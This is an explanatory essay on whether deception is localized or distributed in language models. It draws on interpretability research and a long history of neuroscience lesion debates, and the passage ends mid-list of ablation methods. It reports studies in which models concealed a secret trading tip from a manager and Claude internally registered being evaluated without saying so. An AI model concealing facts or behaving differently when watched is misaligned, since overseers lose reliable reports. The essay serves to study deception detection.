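# Are deception and goals localized or distributed inside AI models?

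## What it would mean for deception to have a place in a model

A large language model, the AI system behind chatbots and software agents, is a neural network that predicts text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can read its code to learn why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the computation inside the network. One aim is to tell whether a model is deceiving the people who use or supervise it, and what goals its behaviour serves.

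Watching what a model says and does is not enough to detect deception, since a competent deceiver would behave well when tested. This raises the practical question of whether an overseer could find the part of a model that deceives, and then monitor or remove it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the hope as a "brain scan" for models. The scan would find flaws, including tendencies to lie or deceive, and developers would repeat it after each attempt to fix them, as a doctor repeats an MRI after treatment.

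Anthropic has already tried interpretability methods as working tools in an alignment assessment, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool from the model's pre-release audit, which translates a model's internal numbers into English. The tool revealed cases in which Claude represented internally that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

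Scanning a model for deception presupposes that the model contains something to detect. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compared the study of brains with the study of neural networks, asked whether a model's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive are localized in particular parts of the model or distributed throughout it. They added that researchers had focused mostly on such questions about mechanisms, and much less on the prior question of what would count as lying or deceiving in a model.

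### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which made this view of transformers common.

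The stream passes through a series of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream itself only carries information between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head processing the word "it" might copy information from a noun ten words back. Neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function to produce a single number. The larger that number, the more of the neuron's fixed pattern the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and a sampling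 rule picks one, usually with some randomness.

Because everything is added to the stream, the final scores are a sum with one term for each head and each block of neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use it to examine how much a given head contributed directly to a given word. A head can also contribute indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

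A model's components are its neurons, attention heads and layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations. Its strength at any moment is a single number, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the pattern and adding up the results.

### Three questions in one

"Is deception localized or distributed?" combines at least three questions: how many components carry the property, how many directions it takes to describe it, and whether those components or directions serve anything else. A toy case shows how far the answers can diverge.

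Suppose a layer has only four neurons, and whenever the model deceives, each neuron's activation is higher by 1 than it would otherwise have been. The change is (1, 1, 1, 1). It lies along the direction *d* = (½, ½, ½, ½), which is scaled to have length 1, and its strength along *d* is ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2.

Silencing the first neuron shrinks the change to (0, 1, 1, 1) and its strength to 1.5, so three quarters of the signal remains. Silencing any one of the other neurons instead would leave the same strength. The property is therefore distributed evenly over components. It is also low-dimensional, meaning that one or a few directions capture it. Here one direction is enough, and subtracting 2*d* from the activations removes the whole change. If the change had been (2, 0, 0, 0), its strength along its own direction would also have been 2, but silencing the first neuron would have removed all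 of it.

The third question is whether a part or signal is specific, meaning that it serves one function and few others. Suppose the same four neurons also respond to French text, with the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The first neuron now rises by 1 for both a deceptive answer in English and an honest answer in French, so an overseer who watches only that neuron cannot tell them apart. French adds ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = 0 along *d*. None of the neurons is specific to deception, but the direction is, at least for French. The direction might still respond to fiction or sarcasm, which only tests on such text would show.

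Real models show both patterns. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, uses "local representation" for the idea that single neurons correspond to understandable concepts, and observes that some neurons do and many do not. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), whose title refers to this middle ground, discusses both the search for specialized neurons and the search for directions that may run across every unit. A leading explanation for why concepts are spread across neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their directions. Researchers at Anthropic noted in 2023 that "distributed" is itself ambiguous, because people use it both for this overlap and for the fact that a representation can combine several independent features.

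It hardly makes sense to ask whether a concept is represented in one entry of the residual stream or many, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The question makes more sense for neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which gives a concept some reason to line up with a single neuron.

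Where deception appears to be located can also depend on how importance is measured, because a neuron can be very active during deception without contributing to it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of language models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, looked for neurons that serve one human language more than another. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire gave different results from ranking them by how much disturbing them changes the model's predictions. Most models had some localizable language-specific structure on either measure, but the choice of measure affected which language's structure could be localized and how cleanly.

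### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers have long distinguished lying from deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) opens with the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it. A lie can therefore be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. To deceive, on the traditional view, is to intentionally cause a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

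Some philosophers reject the intention clause. They hold that a guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence is lying, even though he expects to convince no one. The clause is even harder to apply to models, since it is unclear what would count as an intention. Two less demanding definitions avoid some of these problems. Lying is stating something while representing it as false. Deception is producing a false belief in someone in pursuit of an end, whether by lies, omissions or misleading truths. "Stating" here means putting something forward as true, which excludes the cases that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists as falsehoods but not lies: jokes, metaphor, fiction, role play and plain error.

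An example in the encyclopedia can be extended to cover all three methods. Mary is dating John, and last night she went out with her former boyfriend, Valentino. John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week. If she says "No", she lies. If John asks only how her week has been, and she describes every evening but that one so that he keeps thinking she has not seen Valentino, she deceives by omission. In the original version, she answers his first question by saying that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true but leads John to conclude that she did not go out with him.

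Research on AI systems uses much the same division. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", such as an accurate claim about a system's capabilities that misleads people about its usefulness. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with software tools, uses the labels falsification, concealment and equivocation. Under its definition, an agent conceals something only if it knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. An agent that admits its work is incomplete, or relies on a corrupted result it had no reason to suspect, has not deceived anyone. The benchmark classifies behaviour from the record of what the agent did, without making claims about intent. That is sensible for a benchmark but offers limited help in deciding what to look for inside a model.

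### What a deceiver has to represent

Mary's "No" requires only that she represent what happened, and so represent her answer as false. The sentence about mononucleosis also requires her to represent what John currently believes and predict what he will infer from the news of an illness. An omission likewise depends on what the listener will assume if nobody corrects him. A monitor that fires when a model states something it represents as false would therefore catch the "No" but miss the mononucleosis sentence and the omission.

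The last requirement for deception is that the speaker has something to gain. This distinguishes deception from accidentally misleading someone with true but badly chosen words. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, frame this in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, where knowing any two helps an observer infer the third. An observer can fairly safely guess an animal's desires (food, safety, mates) and so infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

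They also warn that behaviour can mislead people without any of this machinery. An opossum that plays dead is acting on instinct. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably doing something similar, giving a trained response to a cue. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe, and would change if that changed. This last kind, strategic deception, is the one that worries people who think about advanced AI. A trained reflex might well have a small place in a model that researchers could find, but finding it would be little evidence of where strategic deception is, or whether it has a place at all.

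An output can look deceptive even if the system that produced it does not represent the listener's beliefs or act on them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a machine that tosses two coins, one for whether it trades on inside information and one for whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but nothing in the machine connects the denial to the trade. Shkolnikov then tests two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of a trading system that has acted on a secret tip. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about it than when the manager did. The listener's knowledge therefore had a causal effect, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in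 Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was framed positively, and 8 points and 1 point when it was framed negatively.

The evidence that gain drove the concealment was weaker. Models told that their objective was to maximise returns concealed more even when concealing would forfeit the profit, which is odd if that objective was driving the behaviour. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks did not adequately show that the models had registered the payoffs.

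Another of these experiments shows that instructing a model to make a secret choice doesn't mean it has stored one. Models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run up to that point was identical, so there was no particular option to find, and when asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the text specified the secret option, they put about 99.9% of their probability on it. The same caution applies to lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that models trained to lie in order to test detectors often fail a basic requirement, that the model verifiably believe the opposite of what it says.

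### Possible answers

The ingredients of deception may differ in how localized they are. A model could represent truth along one or two directions, track listeners' beliefs with machinery it also uses for ordinary conversation, and have no fixed place for what it stands to gain. Deception as a whole might then have no dedicated mechanism, just as a chess program can repeatedly play a recognisable tactic without having a part dedicated to it. The table lists the main possibilities for deception as a whole; lying alone could fall in a different row.

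| Possible answer | What the model would contain | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Localized and specific | A small set of components that carries deception and does little else | Removing those components stops lies, omissions and misleading truths in many settings, and leaves honest conversation and planning intact |
| Low-dimensional but spread out | One or a few directions, each running across thousands of neurons | Removing any few components changes little; strength along the direction tracks deception in unfamiliar settings; subtracting the direction reduces deception at little cost to other abilities |
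| Assembled from general abilities | Representations of truth, of listeners and of goals that also serve honest tasks, combined as the situation requires | Detectors trained on one kind of deception fail on others; interventions that reduce deception also damage honest skills, such as explaining something to a person who holds a mistaken belief |

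## How neuroscience argued over whether mental functions have places

Brain researchers have argued over much the same possibilities since about 1800. Some thought that each mental function has its own area of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while others thought that the cortex works as a whole. Experiments supported both views. Most of the experimenters described what they saw accurately, and when they were wrong, it was usually in interpreting it.

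### From skull bumps to a speech area

The idea that different parts of the cortex do different things dates from the mid-1700s, but according to *The birth of localization theory* (2010) it had no impact until the physician Franz Joseph Gall took it up in the early 1800s. Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties and assigned each one an organ in the brain. He believed that a well-developed organ pushes out the skull above it, and that the resulting bumps reveal a person's character. One of his faculties was cunning, which is close to deception and which his follower Johann Spurzheim renamed "secretiveness".

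Gall's evidence was poor. He looked for people with a marked trait and then for a bump on the skull that they shared. When someone had the bump but not the trait, he could say that another organ of the brain was counteracting it, so no counterexample could refute his theory. Regions of the cortex do differ in function, as he claimed, but he was wrong about the bumps and about most of the functions he assigned to the regions.

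Jean Pierre Flourens turned to experiment instead. *Goltz against cerebral localization* (Gamboa, 2020) describes him as the first scientist to damage animal brains systematically to learn what the parts do. Flourens compared each animal's behaviour before and after the operation and concluded that every part of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, contributes equally to its functions. He cut away successive slices, and Gall objected that this "mutilates all the organs at once". Serendip Studio, which quotes the remark, agrees that slicing was a poor way to look for localized functions. If the cortex is made up of many small areas with different functions, a slice removes a little of many of them and the animal gets somewhat worse at everything, just as it would if the cortex were undivided.

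Flourens's view prevailed until 1861, though a minority of doctors still believed one of Gall's claims, that verbal memory was located in the part of the brain behind the eyes. They studied people who had lost their speech after strokes and other injuries. W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived* gives the example of Jonathan Swift, who near the end of his life could not speak normally but seemed to understand everything, and once shouted angrily at a servant.

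Then Paul Broca, a French surgeon, examined the brain of a patient who had been able to say only "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and, according to *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgical technique, confirmed the result in 12 more patients over the following years. This was far better evidence than a skull bump, because Broca could compare a particular loss with an actual brain. But Broca had kept the brain whole, and when Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned it in 2007, they found that the damage ran deep into the white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions. The patient's loss of speech therefore can't be attributed only to damage in the surface area now named after Broca.

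### The motor map

Before 1870, physiologists generally believed that the cortex did not respond to electricity. That year, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied current to the cortex of dogs and saw the animals move. Stimulating different spots moved different parts of the body, as Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues recount in *A robust role for motor cortex* (2023). The London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had inferred something similar from epilepsy. In some of his patients, a seizure began as a spasm in one part of the body and then spread to neighbouring parts in order, which suggested that a disturbance was moving across a map of the body in the brain.

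David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist who admired Jackson, extended the experiments to many species. In an 1873 summary, he called the individual folds of the brain "separate and distinct centers". The summary was reprinted the next year in *Experimental Researches in Cerebral Pathology*.

The current used to stimulate the brain spreads, so the experimenter does not know exactly which tissue it has reached. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz rejected evidence from stimulation for this reason, and according to Gamboa many of his colleagues at first shared the worry. Ferrier and others responded by both stimulating a region to see what moved and destroying it to see what the animal could no longer do.

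*Progress in Neurology* (1902) reported that Charles Sherrington and Albert Grünbaum had confirmed the map in chimpanzees, orang-utans and gorillas, where it ran in order from the face at the bottom of the strip to the leg at the top. Researchers have known where the motor cortex is since 1870, but they still disagree about what it computes. Later recordings, which Lopes and colleagues review, linked its activity to muscle force and to the direction and speed of movement, while long stimulation at a single point produced complex movements involving many muscles.

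### Goltz's dog and Ferrier's monkey

The two sides debated in London in August 1881, at the seventh International Medical Congress. *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000) puts the audience at 3,000 of the world's leading medical figures. Goltz spoke first, and compared the localizers' theories to an apple that might "look very tempting and still have a worm inside." He complained that the localizers could not agree on where their centres were or explain why animals recovered after losing them.

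Goltz had spent six years destroying large parts of dogs' brains, at first by drilling holes in the skull and washing brain matter out with a jet of water, and later with rotating drills and blades. He told the congress that a dog that had lost most of the grey matter of both hemispheres could still see, hear, taste, smell and feel, though dully, and could still move, though clumsily. He said it had no definite paralysis, but described it as demented.

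Goltz's crude methods were partly deliberate, as Gamboa shows. He reasoned that if functions had separate places, an imprecise jet of water would damage different places in different dogs and so produce different symptoms. He performed one such operation on 51 dogs and saw much the same symptoms in all of them. The argument is clever, but it has the flaw that Gall had found in Flourens's work, since a large enough hole will damage part of most centres every time.

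Goltz's other argument was stronger. If an animal can still see after losing a brain region, that region is not the only one that can support sight. If the animal goes blind, it may be because the region is gone or because the operation had a side effect, such as a temporary disturbance elsewhere in the brain. Goltz therefore trusted functions that survived far more than functions that disappeared, and he counted a loss as evidence only if it was permanent and occurred in every case. He had learned this caution from his own mistake. In 1876 he reported that some dogs had permanently lost the ability to hold things with their front paws, but three years later he found that he had not watched them for long enough.

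Goltz accepted that the areas of the cortex were not all equivalent, but he denied that it contained small, sharply bounded centres. Gamboa argues that Goltz's opponents had evidence for localized symptoms but inferred localized functions too easily, since that step needed further assumptions. Damage at one point may reliably stop an animal from walking even if the brain does not produce walking at that point.

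Ferrier replied that Goltz's dogs might be relying on the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex, and that nobody should draw general conclusions from one species. He and Gerald Yeo had used a heated wire to make small, clean lesions in monkeys, and antiseptics to prevent inflammation. Destroying part of the motor region caused lasting paralysis. Destroying the occipital lobes and the neighbouring angular gyri left a monkey completely blind but still able to move, hear, smell and taste.

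That Thursday afternoon the members went to King's College to see the animals. The fullest account is the one that the *Lancet* published that month, which an American journal reprinted in 1882 as *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*. Visitors could feel large gaps in the skull of Goltz's dog, yet apart from some clumsiness there was little to distinguish it from a normal dog. The reporter thought it seemed quite intelligent and saw no sign of dementia. (Later histories are less flattering: in the account that Lopes and colleagues give, the dog showed no fear at the crack of a whip and ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face.)

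Ferrier had brought two monkeys. Seven months earlier, he had destroyed the left motor area of one, and its right side was still partly paralysed. Its face had recovered within a fortnight and it could lift its right leg, but it had never regained the use of its right arm, and its muscles were becoming rigid. When Jean-Martin Charcot, the most famous neurologist of the day, saw it, he exclaimed, "It's a patient!" The other monkey had lost its supposed hearing centres, and it took no notice when someone fired percussion caps near its head.

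The *Lancet*'s reporter wondered whether a monkey's brain might be built differently from a dog's, or whether the lesions differed in extent. To settle at least the second question, the experimenters agreed to have the brains examined. They had the dog and the paralysed monkey killed under deep anaesthesia and gave the brains to a committee of four, Klein, Langley, Purser and Schäfer. Onlookers could already see that the monkey's lesion was where Ferrier had predicted. The dog still had considerable parts of its cortex, including some that Ferrier regarded as motor centres.

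The full anatomical reports came out in five papers in 1883. Klein examined the left side of the dog's brain, Langley the right, and Schäfer the monkey's brain and spinal cord. The reports broadly confirmed the first impression. According to Tyler and Malessa, the committee found a well-defined lesion in the monkey and much less extensive damage in the dog than Goltz had claimed. But in *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain*, Langley warned readers not to trust the woodcuts in the committee's preliminary account. One of them showed a thick mass of connective tissue as uninjured cortex, which made the dog's brain look more intact than it was.

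Ferrier won, and on monkeys his side was right. But the examination showed only that this dog was a poor counterexample. It could not show that a complete lesion would have paralysed a dog, and later work showed that it would not have. In 1892 Goltz described dogs from which he had removed the whole cerebrum, including one that he kept alive for 18 months. He reported evidence that it retained functions it should have lost, including movement. Sherrington found that a dog could run, leap and turn after nearly all the fibres from its cortex to its spinal cord had degenerated.

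Part of the explanation is an anatomical difference that the *Lancet* had raised as a possibility. In humans and some other primates, fibres from the cortex run straight to the spinal cells that drive the muscles. In most other mammals, as Lopes and colleagues explain, the fibres mostly end on intermediate cells instead, and the rest of the brain can produce most movements by itself. Ferrier was right to warn against generalising from dogs, but his warning applied equally to monkeys.

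Further lesion experiments did not settle what the motor cortex is for in a dog or a rat, because the animals kept passing the tests. Lopes and colleagues instead had rats cross an obstacle course. Over repeated trials, rats with and without motor cortex did equally well on many measures, but when the obstacles unexpectedly gave way under them, the rats with lesions were clearly impaired. The researchers propose that the motor cortex makes movement robust when a surprise demands a quick response. If they are right, experimenters who tested only practised behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the region was dispensable. Anyone who removes part of a language model and then checks it only on familiar prompts could make the same mistake.

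### Lashley's rats

By the early twentieth century, localization was the standard view. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, posed the most serious challenge to it. He wanted to find where the brain stores a learned habit, so he trained rats in mazes, destroyed different amounts of cortex in different places, and counted their errors. In a 1929 book, he reported that the errors depended heavily on how much cortex was destroyed and hardly at all on where. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes the two principles he drew from these results. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action is the rule that performance of a complex function declines in proportion to the extent of the injury.

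The 1929 samples were small, so in 1933 Lashley and Wiley published a larger test in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, with 127 operated rats and 60 normal ones. They used four mazes with the same zigzag plan but 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys. Each rat learned one of these and then, with few exceptions, a fifth maze with 8 blind alleys, which allowed comparison across the groups. A rat ran five trials a day until it completed ten in a row without an error or reached a limit of 150 trials (100 in the fifth maze). A device in the floor recorded the errors. The experimenters reconstructed each lesion from brain slices without looking at the rat's scores.

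The correlation between the size of the lesion and the number of errors ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first four mazes, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the fifth maze, normal rats made about 33 errors after the first trial. Rats that had lost less than a tenth of their cortex averaged 53, those that had lost between 20 and 29 per cent averaged 293, and those that had lost between 30 and 39 per cent averaged 449. Lashley and Wiley fitted a curve to the results,

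E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 L),

where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with roughly every ten percentage points of cortex lost. There was no threshold below which damage was harmless.

This is good evidence for mass action. The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker than textbooks later suggested. To compare areas, Lashley and Wiley chose 51 rats whose damage lay mostly in a single area and averaged about 16 per cent of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor area made 154 errors, those with damage to the touch area 173, and those with damage to the visual area 157. These counts are very similar, but rats with damage to the auditory area made only 92 errors. Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether the areas were exactly equivalent. They also failed to confirm a well-known result from the 1929 book, that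 brain damage makes hard mazes disproportionately harder than easy ones.

Individual rats also varied widely around the averages. Two rats had each lost 29.4 per cent of their cortex. One made 38 errors in the fifth maze after its first trial, close to a normal score, and the other made 1,192. Lashley and Wiley found nothing in the position or depth of the lesions to explain such exceptions.

The main objection to Lashley's conclusion is that a rat can solve a maze using several senses, including sight, smell, touch, hearing and the feel of its own turns. If each sense depends on its own patch of cortex, a small lesion would remove some of one kind of information, and a large lesion would remove several kinds. Because the maze score reflects all these senses together, errors would increase with the size of the damage and depend little on its location, even though every patch had a fixed job.

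Lashley and Wiley considered a version of this objection in which some rats rely mainly on sight and others mainly on another sense. They replied that depriving a rat of a sense harms its maze learning much less than damaging the part of the cortex that serves that sense. That is a good reply to the view that the visual cortex helps only by passing on what the eyes see. But it doesn't answer the broader objection, because they admitted that the visual cortex might do some other specialised work that mazes require.

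Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, tested equipotentiality more directly with one of Lashley's own maze designs. They trained 22 rats, operated on them, and then tested how well they had kept the habit. Lesions of 5 to 10 per cent of the cortex in the parietal area, towards the back of the brain, significantly increased errors, but lesions of comparable size at the front tip did not. Equal amounts of cortex were therefore not interchangeable for this habit, although the deficits were small and each group had only five or six rats.

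Lashley never claimed that everything was spread out. In the 1933 summary of earlier work, 13 of 22 measurements showed a strong relation between the size of the damage and performance, and six showed almost none. Some abilities depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) reports that he concluded in his 1950 article, *In Search of the Engram*, that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. People who cite him as having shown that memory is everywhere tend to leave out the qualification "within functional areas".

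### H.M. and the search for the memory trace

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the outer cortex. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison, known in the literature as H.M. until his death in 2008, could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could hold a conversation, scored above average on an intelligence test, and remembered much of his early life.

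Milner also asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily over three days, although each day he did not remember doing it before. Memory turned out to be several functions rather than one. Lashley's error counts could not have distinguished them, because a rat would enter blind alleys whether it had forgotten the maze or lost the skill of running it.

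H.M.'s case showed that a particular region is critical for forming one kind of memory. It also suggested that the memories end up elsewhere, because his older ones survived the operation. As in 1881, a later examination revised the anatomical details. Scoville thought he had removed about eight centimetres of tissue on each side, but brain scans in the 1990s showed a lesion of about five, with part of the hippocampus still in place.

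Lashley had failed to find the engram, the physical trace of a memory. Experimenters began to isolate engrams once they could tag individual cells. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's laboratory in Toronto killed a small set of neurons that had probably helped store a fear memory in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The mice lost the memory. Killing a similar number of other neurons in the same region had no such effect. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tagged hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a particular box. The mice later froze in a different box when the experimenters switched those cells on with light.

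In 2022, Tonegawa's group surveyed 247 regions of the mouse brain and found 117 that were likely to hold part of the trace of a single fear memory. Reactivating the tagged cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating them in one. A memory of this kind is therefore distributed across the brain, but within each region it depends on particular cells. Lashley was right that the trace was spread out, but he could not have found it by removing whole areas of tissue, because a large lesion destroys the memory's cells along with thousands of unrelated neighbours.

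### Which functions turned out to have places

Localization has succeeded most clearly for movement and the early stages of the senses. The motor map held up through every change of method, and researchers still place the visual cortex in the occipital lobes, where Ferrier's German contemporary Hermann Munk located vision. Even for these functions, finding the right locations took decades. An 1894 report, *The Localisation of Sensation in the Brain*, describes a dispute over touch. Ferrier placed it in the hippocampal gyrus, while two of his allies, Horsley and Schäfer, chose a different fold. Today's textbooks place it elsewhere, in a strip just behind the motor area. Goltz was right that the localizers contradicted one another, but they were disagreeing about the location of a function that did have one.

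Speech is partly localized. Damage to certain regions of the left hemisphere disrupts it far more often than damage elsewhere, but by 1933, as Lashley and Wiley noted, doctors had reported exceptions for practically every region of the cortex outside the primary sensory and motor areas. Forming new memories of events depends on a critical region, but the memories themselves are spread out. Neither maze learning nor any of the character traits Gall began with has a single place in the brain. Deception and the pursuit of a goal look more like those traits than like a localized function such as moving a finger.

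Whether a function seemed to have a place depended as much on how experimenters defined it as on how complex it was. Goltz removed both occipital lobes from a dog and found that it avoided obstacles and walked around sheets of white paper on the floor, which healthy dogs trampled over. He concluded that it could see but could not recognise what it saw. An opponent who used "vision" to mean recognition would have taken the same dog as confirmation that vision was in the occipital lobes. Further operations could not have settled this disagreement, because the two sides meant different things by "vision". They needed separate words for seeing and recognising, just as the case of H.M. made it necessary to split "memory". "Deception" may also need splitting, because a lie and a misleading truth make different demands on the speaker.

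### The present dispute

Few neuroscientists now hold either of the original positions. The debate is now about how much of psychology they can explain by assigning functions to brain areas. *The tip of the iceberg*, a 2024 paper subtitled "A Call to Embrace Anti-Localizationism in Human Neuroscience Research", criticizes the field for still being largely preoccupied with matching brain areas to complex psychological processes and to features of mental disorders. It grants that this approach has made substantive contributions, but regards them as only part of the explanation. Its criticism is about complex processes, so it does not dispute the motor map.

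Other critics question the division of the cortex into areas. Anatomists draw borders between areas using cell structure, connections and other features, but the borders seldom match from one feature to another. Gradual changes across the cortex and networks that span many areas may be as important to the brain's organisation as the areas are.

Defenders of localization reply that these attacks target an outdated version of it. *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (2016) uses the name "absolutism" for the view that each part of the brain has one function and should get one description. Physiological evidence counts against absolutism, since brain areas seem to process different information and perform different tasks depending on the context. Many theorists have concluded that localization fails, but the alternative is to give up only the demand that areas and functions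 match one to one. iCog's *functional localisation* also says that localization need not assume such a match. On this contextualist view, an area can make a definite contribution in each situation, and that contribution can vary between situations.

The contextualist defence seems right about brains, but an area whose function depends on context is localized without being specific, and an overseer of AI systems would want specificity. If a component of a model worked this way, an alarm attached to it might go off during tactful conversations as well as deceptive ones.

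## What removing a part shows in brains and in models

Broca, Ferrier and Lashley used the effects of brain damage to infer what parts of the brain do. Language model researchers reason the same way when they switch off part of a network and see what fails. They can remove parts far more precisely than any surgeon can, but the inference has weaknesses that precision does not fix.

### From damage to function

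A patient with damage to one brain area may read badly for several reasons. The area may be where the brain processes written words. Reading may be so hard that almost any large injury would affect it. The area may supply something general, such as attention. Or the injury may have cut fibres that connect other regions and only pass through the area.

Researchers therefore also look for abilities that the damage spares. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), a review of lesion techniques, defines a dissociation as damage that impairs one function but not another. In a double dissociation, damage to a different area impairs the second function but not the first. Suppose healthy people score about 95 out of 100 on both a reading test and an arithmetic test, and two groups of patients score as follows (the numbers are invented).

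| | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to area A | 45 | 90 |
| Damage to area B | 90 | 45 |

The top row alone is weak evidence for a reading area. Both tasks might use the same general resource, with reading needing more of it. Losing half of it could then lower the reading score to 45 and leave arithmetic at 90.

The bottom row rules out a single shared resource. Patients with damage to B read better than patients with damage to A but are worse at arithmetic, so they would need to have both more and less of the resource left, which is impossible. The tasks must therefore depend on at least two things, which the two injuries affected differently. This doesn't show that area A does the reading. It might supply sharp vision, and reading might be the only one of the two tests that needs it.

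Researchers cannot choose where a patient's brain damage falls. Strokes follow the blood vessels, as Bell and Bultitude point out, so a lesion almost never matches the borders of the area being studied. Researchers also tend to see patients days, weeks or years after the injury, when the rest of the brain may have reorganised to compensate. In animal experiments, they can control both the place and the timing of the damage.

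### Effects at a distance

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that temporarily silencing Nif, a region of the zebra finch brain, immediately disrupted the bird's learned courtship song. Permanently destroying Nif also disrupted the song, but the song recovered within days. A finch can therefore sing without Nif, although the sudden silencing had made the region look essential.

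The explanation lay in HVC, a second song region that receives input from Nif. When Nif suddenly went quiet, HVC stopped working properly too. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC recovered over the same days as the song. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that an intervention's effect depends on both the targeted part and how everything connected to it responds.

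Otchy and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the motor cortex of rats. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* (2015), that people could have suspected such distant effects, but nobody had shown them so explicitly. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, said in Reardon's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015) that the more precise the new techniques are, the more careful researchers have to be.

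Temporarily disrupting a brain area and permanently damaging it can even have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control where people look. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, but healthy people got better at it when researchers briefly disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses.

Recovery can also mislead, because behaviour can return to normal while the mechanism remains abnormal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to their original form, but some activity in HVC was still abnormal.

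Removing one part at a time can also miss a function that either of two parts can perform. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Li and others on a region at the front of the mouse brain whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. Each hemisphere has a copy of the region. When the experimenters briefly silenced one copy, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. Apparently, either copy could keep the plan for the movement and restore it to the other.

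### Ways to remove part of a model

An experimenter can silence a single attention head in a model without touching its neighbours, run the same prompt with and without the change, and then undo it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so nothing heals between one test and the next. The experimenter does have to decide what to put in place of the head's output:

- *Zero-ablation* replaces the output with zeros.
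- *Mean-ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over many texts.
- *Activation patching* replaces it with the output that the same component produced on another prompt, for example one that asked for honesty.

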